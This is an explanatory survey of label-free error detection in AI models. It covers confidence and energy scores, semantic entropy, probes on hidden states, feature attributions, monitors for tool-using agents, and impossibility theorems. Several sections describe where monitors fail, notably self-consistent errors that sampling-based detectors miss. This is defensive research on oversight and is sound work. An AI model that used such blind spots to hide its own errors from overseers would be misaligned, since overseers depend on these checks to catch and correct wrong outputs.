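# Detecting model errors without labels from explanations and internal signals

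## What it means to detect an error without a label

An error detector is a rule that scores how likely each output of an AI model is to be wrong. People usually build and check detectors with labels, which record either the correct answers or which outputs were correct. Label-free error detection is the attempt to do this using only what an overseer can observe when nobody knows the right answer: how much probability the model gave its answer, which parts of the input the answer depended on, and what numbers the network computed along the way. Much of the research concerns language models, which write just as fluently when the content is false. Researchers call a fluent but false output a hallucination.

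Suppose a hospital doctor asks a language model to read a patient's twenty-year history and name the likeliest diagnosis, and the model names an uncommon one. The symptoms fit several diseases and no specialist has worked through the file, so the doctor must decide whether to order a test without a reference answer to check the diagnosis against. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes this problem as common. Reliable ground truth in medicine is often missing or expensive, especially for complex or novel queries, which makes it hard to tell an error from an unconventional diagnosis that deserves a second look. A specialist could probably settle the question in an afternoon, and a detector is useful if it helps the doctor choose which files to send for that review.

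### Where labels can be missing

The term "label-free" covers very different methods. None of them has a label for the new output being checked, since that label would already show whether the output is wrong. They differ in whether labels were used earlier, to fit the detector's parameters or to set its threshold, the score above which an output counts as suspect.

Most probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers, need labels during training but not when they are used. The error classifier in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) also needed labels for training, which came from a program or a stronger model that marked reasoning steps right or wrong. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives a common reason for accepting this need for labels, which is that detectors that use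 no labelled data have had limited accuracy.

Labels can also enter at later steps, when a threshold is set or a method is tuned. A model's confidence in its answer needs no fitting, but *FaithSCAN* (2026) points out that turning an uncertainty score into a decision takes a carefully chosen threshold. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trains its classifier on unlabelled answers, but it uses a separate validation set of 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose which network layer to read, how many directions in its activations to keep, and where to divide the answers into presumed true and presumed false. A hundred labels are easy to collect for quiz questions but may be impossible to get for the doctor's hard cases.

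A stricter standard comes from Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They study AI agents that use software tools to serve airline and retail customers, and that sometimes fail silently. In one run the agent had to change a reservation. It looked up the customer's details, passed the customer to a human with a courteous message, and never made the change. No tool reported an error. To catch such runs, Naagarajan and Streif start from a set of trusted runs, successes that a company can recognise from what happened afterwards. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for the trusted runs, $D$ for the score the monitor gives a run, and $\alpha$ for the share of good runs the operator will tolerate flagging. A monitor is label-free if

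$$\theta = \hat{E}(\mathcal{B}), \qquad \theta_{thr} = Q_{1-\alpha}(\{D(b) : b \in \mathcal{B}\}),$$

where $\hat{E}$ is the fitting procedure, $\theta$ stands for all the fitted numbers, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the trusted runs fall. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the alarm goes off for any run that scores above the 90th percentile of the good ones. No record of a failure may enter before the monitor goes into use. Adding several signals together with equal weights respects the definition. Tuning the weights on labelled failures breaks it, even if the tuning consists of one small adjustment.

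Calling a run "trusted" requires someone to know that it succeeded, and that knowledge is itself a correctness label. The definition therefore excludes records of failure but still requires records of success. An airline's database will eventually show whether a booking changed, but a question that nobody can answer provides no trusted runs. The trusted set can contain some errors. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into it at rates up to 30%, their activation-based detector ranked runs as well as before. But 87% of the runs in that experiment were failures, so unfiltered logs would have contained a much higher share of failures than they tested.

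### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose the same model is given the same patient file in two possible worlds. In world A, the patient has the disease the model predicted. In world B, the patient has a different disease, but the file up to today is identical. The model therefore computes the same internal numbers in both worlds, produces the same confidence and relies on the same lines of the file. A detector has only this information to work from, so its score is also the same. Whether or not it raises an alarm, it will be wrong in one of the two worlds.

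A detector cannot avoid this problem by randomizing. If it flags the answer with probability $p$, it errs with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B, so its error probability is at least one half in one of them. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves this lower bound for any question whose answer differs between two worlds that produce identical evidence. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) contains a version of this result for classifiers, in which two models of the data assign opposite labels to the same two inputs and any classifier's accuracies under the two models sum to exactly 1.

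Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, extend the argument to a whole deployment. They imagine an evaluator who knows the full distribution of the old labelled data and of the new inputs, but has none of the new labels. This evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption determines how correct labels depend on inputs there. Two popular assumptions are covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input does not, and label shift, where the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which both assumptions fit the observed data but imply different error rates, so no estimator can be right under both.

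Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it gives a more precise description of the inputs but not the missing labels, as Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Sampling more answers from the model has a similar limit. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, construct a task with $M$ possible actions, exactly one of them bad, where the model proposes all $M$ equally often no matter which one is bad. With $M$ at 100, 99% of proposals are good, but even a million samples would not reveal the bad one. Identifying it requires information from outside the sampling. Sunkaraneni and colleagues mention running the code, tests, proof checking, and a reviewer who knows something relevant to the task.

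Looking inside the model is a better reply, but it has limits. *SIFT* (2026) proves that a detector which sees only how a model's outputs respond to a fixed set of interventions cannot separate two mechanisms that respond identically, however large the detector is. This is a reason to read internal states, since mechanisms with the same outward behaviour may differ inside. In the doctor's case, however, the difference is a fact about the patient, and nothing inside differs. Internal signals can show a great deal about how a model reached its answer, but inferring from them whether the answer is true always requires an assumption.

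The price of refusing to make one can be calculated in some settings. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data, a neighbouring problem. In one world the normal inputs have drifted. In the other a share $\pi$ of the stream consists of outliers that resemble the most unusual normal inputs. The two streams look identical. A label-free rule that keeps false alarms at or below a share $\alpha$ in the drift world can catch at most

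$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the outliers in the contaminated one. With $\alpha$ at 10%, that ceiling is about 92% when outliers make up 1% of the stream and 53% when they make up 10%. A rule with access to labels could catch all of them.

Another theorem is relevant to monitors that learn only from successes. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model a world as a set of true statements. The detector sees true statements one at a time, can ask whether the language model can output any given statement, and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. This is impossible for most collections of candidate worlds, because true examples alone may never rule out a larger world that contains all of them. It becomes possible for every countable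 collection once the detector also sees statements marked false. This standard is strict, since the detector must determine whether even one falsehood exists and be correct for every possible order of the examples. A monitor that only ranks suspicious runs above sound ones can fall far short of this standard and still save an operator a lot of reading.

None of these results shows that the bad world is likely. A model that learned medicine from accurate textbooks is not equally likely to be in world A and world B, and Han and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not rule out label-free guarantees once some assumption links the old data to the new. The questions for any detector are therefore which assumption it makes and how often that assumption holds.

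### What each signal takes for granted

Detecting errors from confidence rests on the assumption that the model tends to give its wrong answers lower probability than its right ones.

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, or the hidden state. In the models that Naagarajan and Streif monitored, the list for one word-piece at one layer contained between 3,584 and 8,192 numbers. A detector can use these lists without knowing what any entry means, for instance by measuring how far the list for a new run lies from the average over trusted runs. This assumes that failures produce unusual activations. The method of Du and colleagues relies on a related assumption, that false answers lie further out than true ones along the main directions in which activations vary. Both methods can miss a mistake that produces ordinary activations.

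Attributions are numbers that state how much each part of the input, or each component inside the network, contributed to an output. For the diagnosis, they might give most of the weight to one blood test and almost none to the patient's travel history, which a doctor could find reassuring or worrying. Zhao and colleagues build an attribution graph, which maps influence from the input words through internal features to the model's next word. Detectors that use attributions assume that errors change what the model relies on and that the attribution method captures the change. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reports a clear failure of that assumption. Its monitor watches the explanations of a model that classifies graphs. Under one type of shift, the harm came through a channel that the explanations do not capture, and the monitor raised no alarm even though the model's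 statistical guarantee failed in every run.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change). To build an error probe, they collect the model's outputs, label each one right or wrong, record the activations behind it, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They have then used labels to check that the probe's signal tracks errors on the old questions, and they assume that it also does so on new ones. That assumption is safest when the new questions resemble the old ones, and weakest on questions too hard for anyone to label, which is where people would most like to use the probe.

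### Scoring a detector

Researchers test these detectors on questions with known answers, which they hide from the detector. The usual summary is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random wrong output as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare but leaves out the problem of choosing one. FPR@95 does depend on a threshold. It is the share of right outputs the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of wrong ones, so lower is better.

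A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when most answers are right. Zhao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR@95 of 37% for their classifier on arithmetic steps, meaning that it flags 37% of correct steps when set to catch 95% of errors. If those rates held for 1,000 answers of which 100 were wrong, the detector would catch 95 errors and also flag 333 of the 900 right answers. Only about 22% of its 428 flags would point to real errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, that figure would drop to about 2.5%.

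In general, when a share $\pi$ of outputs is wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\,\pi}{\text{TPR}\,\pi + \text{FPR}(1-\pi)},$$

where TPR is the fraction of wrong outputs the detector catches and FPR the fraction of right outputs it flags. Naagarajan and Streif used this formula on their own combined detector. On their test runs, where failures were the norm, 98% of its flags were correct. At a failure rate of 5% the same detector would be correct in a quarter of its flags, and at 1% in about 6%. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review and should not replace it.

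Whether 22% is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) sets the goal as making the flagged set match the set of wrong outputs, and counts every mismatch equally. By that count, the detector in the example makes 338 mistakes (333 false alarms and 5 misses), while a detector that never flags anything makes only 100. The example detector is much more useful to someone who can discard every flagged answer. This use is called abstention or selective classification, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) defines two measures for it: coverage, the share of cases that remain, and risk, the error rate among them. In the example, 572 answers remain and 5 of them are wrong, so coverage is 57% and risk has fallen from 10% to 0.9%.

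Lowering the threshold generally reduces both risk and coverage, and the curve between the two shows the trade-offs available to an operator. The curve also depends on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its detector is no better at spotting mistakes. For this reason, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC for comparing detectors. Summarizing the curve by the area under it can also mislead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which that area improves although accuracy and AUROC both get worse, because one very confident error dominates the result. The paper proposes instead counting the wrong answers that the detector accepts as a share of all answers, which is 5 in 1,000 in the example.

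All of these figures describe a detector whose threshold is already set, and setting it to catch 95% of errors requires a collection of known errors. Without known errors, an operator can fix the false-alarm rate on trusted runs, as Naagarajan and Streif do, but will not know how many failures the detector misses. Even the false-alarm rate holds only while the new data resemble the old. In the experiments in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors with thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of normal inputs went on to flag 19.4% of them.

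## Confidence scores as the baseline to beat

The error detector that needs the least extra computation flags answers with a low probability, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. Attributions and activations take more work to collect. They are worth collecting if they reveal errors that confidence scores miss, or if they work as well as the confidence scores that take a lot of computation but need less of it.

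### Scores from a single answer

A classifier that chooses among $K$ answers first computes one number per answer, called a logit. Write $z_k$ for the logit of answer $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Three error scores follow from these numbers:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

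The first confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, and a low value suggests an error. The entropy $H$ is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The energy $E$ rises when all the logits are low.

Suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first diagnosis gets a probability of 0.67. The entropy is 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the energy is −2.41. Doubling every logit raises the first diagnosis's probability to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats and the energy to −4.14. All three scores now indicate higher confidence, although neither the answer nor its correctness has changed.

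*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to each of the three logits doesn't change the probabilities but lowers the energy to −12.41. Confidence and energy are related by $\ln \max_k p_k = E + \max_k z_k$. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture from an unrelated collection, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, an average of 51% of unfamiliar images were accepted using confidence and 33% using energy. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections. These tests also measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs rather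 than errors, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a forty-token answer 0.015. The usual correction is to average the logarithms over the $N$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of an answer to the input $x$:

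$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x).$$

Both answers now score −0.105. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this average in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and say that it has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification. The average can hide an error. If a thirty-token sentence has 29 routine tokens with probability 0.99, and the name of the drug, the one word that matters, has probability 0.2, the average is −0.063. The sentence then looks safer than the one made of 0.9s.

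### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the observed frequencies, so that among all answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bins $B_\ell$ of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_\ell \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_\ell) - \text{mean confidence}(B_\ell)\big|,$$

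where $n$ is the number of answers. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 60 right, its ECE is 0.30.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without helping to find errors. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that a predictor that always outputs the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated. If a model is right 70% of the time, this predictor assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, and it can't help a doctor decide which patient files to send to a specialist.

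Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by one number $T$, which the operator chooses using labelled data. (Doubling the logits in the diagnosis example was equivalent to setting $T$ to 0.5.) Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that a $T$ of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In the diagnosis example, a $T$ of 2.5 would lower the winning probability from 0.67 to 0.47. When there are only two options, using the same $T$ for every question doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same, but with more options the ranking can shift somewhat.

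### Scores that need extra queries

An overseer can also ask the model about its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a version called P(True), in which the prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, then offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to option A. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50%. Adding solved examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Those examples include labels showing whether earlier answers were right, so a P(True) score that relies on them is not strictly label-free. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short questions, but less on programming and mathematical word problems.

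Stated confidence is simpler still, because the overseer just asks for a number. It works with commercial models that do not disclose token probabilities.

Sampling is the other main approach. A language model picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An overseer can use the share that agree with the main answer as a confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though only the random seed has changed. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

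Counting agreement is awkward when answers are full sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this in three steps. The overseer samples several answers, ten in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. A language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment in both directions, and answers that imply each other go into one group. Finally, the overseer computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which needs no token probabilities, the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

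$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of samples and $n_c$ the number in group $c$.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The semantic entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or 0.80 nats. If all ten differed in wording, an entropy computed over exact strings would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, which greatly overstates the disagreement. If all ten mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

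The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the procedure put these answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Longer texts need more preparation. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a model to split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled new answers to those questions.

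### How well the scores rank errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established maximum softmax probability as the baseline for this field. On a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1.7% error rate, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was 0.93 on photographs sorted into 10 classes and 0.87 with 100 classes, where the classifier's error rate was 21%. The confidence values themselves were unreliable, with the digit classifier averaging 86% on its wrong answers and 91% on random noise. Ranking answers by confidence still worked because right answers tended to get even higher values.

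Six years later, Kadavath and colleagues studied the same question in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. For free-form answers, they used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap widened with model size.

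Farquhar and colleagues then compared scores on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True), even with up to 20 labelled examples in the P(True) prompt. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so they suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

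In comparisons from 2026, sampling methods mostly did best, but which sampling method came out ahead was less consistent. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two scores that summarise how similar the sampled answers are to one another did best overall, but results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that take audio input. Semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat scores based on token probabilities alone, but the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

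AI agents are a harder case. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected 2,094 runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were repairing software, carrying out business workflows and using specialised skills over many steps. The agents succeeded in 73%, 39% and 49% of them. A separate model then read each run's record and produced a confidence score. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the calibration error.

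| Confidence score | Software repair | Business workflows | Skill use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
| Share of ten sampled verdicts, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Token probability of the final action, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.16 |
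| Confidence reasoning graph, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.57 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.11 |

None of these scores ranks failures well. On software repair, the token-probability score had a small calibration error because its average confidence of 0.69 was close to the true success rate, but it ranked failures slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47. The last row is the method that King and colleagues propose, in which a model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates a probability for each from evidence in the record, and multiplies the results. This gave much better probabilities than asking for a number, but about the same ranking.

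These AUROCs are far below the 0.79 reported by Farquhar and colleagues, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. An agent's run can fail because of a tool error or a skipped check many steps before the end, and here the confidence score often came from a different model than the one that did the work. Still, an operator who monitors agents by asking for a confidence score probably gets a weak ranking of which runs are likely to have failed.

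Labels can strengthen the baseline. Mbacke and colleagues trained a small classifier on existing confidence scores and a record of whether the model had answered similar questions correctly. The classifier consistently beat the scores alone. They argue that operators already test systems on labelled questions before deployment, so they may as well use those labels. This is reasonable for a customer-service model, but the method is of little help when nobody can grade the answers.

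### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors do on such failures.

The model first gave its greedy answer, produced by always picking the likeliest next token, and then 15 more answers sampled at random at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. This definition is strict but does not require certainty. A model that departs from its usual answer 5% of the time would still produce 15 matching samples in 46% of attempts.

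Some of the example errors look like common human mistakes. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, one model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs and in informal articles, which may have been in the training data. In another example, a model swapped the new moon and the full moon. These are individual cases, and establishing their causes would require access to the training data.

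For the main test, Tan and colleagues used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA for trivia and SciQ for science. They built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers, so any gap came from the kind of error. They compared three confidence scores with a supervised probe that read the model's hidden states. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four models and both question sets:

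| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on one set and tested on the other | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of the three confidence scores to worse than guessing on errors that Tan and colleagues selected because every sample agreed. Its lowest AUROC was 0.36, for one model on science questions. Much of this decline follows from the selection, because semantic entropy measures agreement between samples. Some right answers vary between samples, so they look more suspicious than the selected errors. The declines of the other detectors are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not select the errors using token probabilities, P(True) or hidden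 states, and the detectors based on these signals still got worse. The probe held up best, but it was trained on labels.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They found more than 50% inconsistency in models' answers across different prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. They conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness.

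Self-consistent errors do not seem to disappear as models get larger. On TriviaQA, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters made 1,124 of them and the one with 70 billion made 3,819, while inconsistent errors fell from 23,560 to 8,165. The self-consistent share of all errors therefore rose from about 5% to 32%. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 29% at 72 billion, also because self-consistent errors increased and inconsistent ones decreased. The number of self-consistent errors did not rise at every step (Llama's peaked at 8 billion parameters). Sampling easily catches inconsistent errors but misses self-consistent ones, so it misses a larger share of errors as models improve.

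These models date from 2024, so assuming that the trend continues in the much stronger models of 2026 is an extrapolation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from newer systems. It measured how consistently 10 frontier models applied 491 concepts when generating an output and when later evaluating it. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This result counts against treating a consistent model as safe, although ten models are few for a correlation and this kind of consistency differs from agreement among repeated samples.

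Tan and colleagues propose to bring in a second model. Different models often make different self-consistent errors. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, five other models repeated between 5% and 29% of its self-consistent errors in the same consistent way. Their detector, the cross-model probe, passes the question and the first model's answer through the second model, called the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score combines the two probes:

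$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on labelled validation data. On self-consistent errors this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets. Detection of inconsistent errors improved slightly as well. The verifier only has to read the answer once, so the method avoids the 10 to 20 extra generations that some earlier cross-model checks needed.

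It is less clear how much of the gain comes from combining two models. An earlier version of the study by Tan and colleagues also reports results for the verifier's probe alone, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering science questions. That model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the original model's hidden states contributed nothing. Combining helped more with small verifiers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 0.813 alone but raised the combined score to 0.845, so its hidden states did contain something that the original model's lacked. For large verifiers, the simplest explanation of the gain is that the bigger model has better information about the answer. This is useful for checking cheap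 models with expensive ones, but less so for the strongest model available, which has no better-informed model to check it.

### What another signal has to add

A respectable overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose 32% of a model's errors are self-consistent, as with the largest Llama model on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy detects each kind of error as well as it did on average in the table. Its AUROC over all errors would be about 0.75. But if those 32% all have an entropy of exactly 0, catching 95% of errors would require flagging every answer, including those with zero entropy, so the FPR@95 would be 100%.

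A new signal can therefore be useful by catching errors among answers with high confidence scores. A direct test is to keep only the questions on which all samples agree and measure whether the signal ranks the wrong answers above the right ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on these questions would suggest that the signal mostly duplicates the information from sampling, even if it does well on the full set. Tan and colleagues' probes pass a version of this test using labels, but a label-free detector would have to pass it without them.

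A detector can also be useful because it needs less computation. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten extra answers and a series of entailment checks for every question. An agent would have to repeat a whole task, which may take a lot of computation or, if the task changes a customer's booking, be impossible to do harmlessly. Activations are already available from the original run. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a substitute for semantic entropy that Oxford researchers built from probes and that needs less computation. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would avoid nearly all the computation of sampling, but it would still fail to flag the aluminium answer.

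## Feature attributions as a warning about a single prediction

Two answers can have the same confidence but depend on different parts of the input. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to the same diagnosis for two patients. For one patient the diagnosis depends mainly on a blood test, and for the other on the name of the hospital at the top of the file. A doctor who could see this difference would probably check the second file first. Attributions are an attempt to measure it, and researchers have turned them into error scores in several ways.

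### How to compute an attribution

Let $F(x)$ be one output of a model, usually the logit of its predicted answer, for an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as pixels, words or measurements.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients needs a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

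$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. It imagines adding the features one at a time and averages the effect of adding feature $i$ over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their baseline values.

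As an example, take a linear model that predicts an infection when its score is positive:

$$F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1.$$

Here $x_1$ is a blood marker, $x_2$ the number of vaccine doses and $x_3$ the days of fever. A patient with values 2, 1 and 4 gets a score of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993.

| Method | Blood marker | Vaccine doses | Days of fever | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
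| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline of an average patient (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The gradient of a linear model is the same for every patient, so it can't show which predictions are suspicious. The next three rows agree because the model is linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows more generally that several gradient-based methods are closely related and, under certain conditions, equivalent. The methods give different attributions when features interact. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the input is (2, 3), gradient times input assigns 6 to each feature, although the output is 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley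 values, with a baseline of zeros, assign 3 to each.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and on the baseline $x'$. If $F$ is a logit and the baseline is fixed, ranking inputs by total attribution gives the same order as ranking them by that logit, which a confidence score can already use. Attributions can therefore add information only through how the total is distributed over the features.

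One natural measure of this is concentration. Dividing each attribution's size by their total size gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the patient above, with an entropy of 0.95 nats (the maximum is 1.10). With the average patient as the baseline, the shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. So the same prediction can look more or less concentrated depending on the choice of baseline, which has nothing to do with the patient.

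It's also unclear whether scattered or concentrated attributions should raise the alarm. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, expected a self-driving network's attributions to focus on the road's lanes during good driving and to scatter before a failure. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, observed nearly the reverse on unfamiliar and manipulated images, where wrong decisions often depended on a small set of features with high attributions. Both may be right about the failures they studied, since a snowstorm and a deceptive sticker cause different problems for a network. But an operator with no labelled errors would have to guess which kind of failure to expect.

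### Removing the most important features

Jha and colleagues built their score on this observation about small sets of features. Their method, attribution-based confidence, makes modified copies of an input by resetting features to the baseline, and it picks feature $j$ with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}.$$

The confidence score is the share of copies for which the model's answer stays the same. Dividing a feature's attribution by its value estimates how sensitive the output is to that feature, assuming the attribution is mostly linear.

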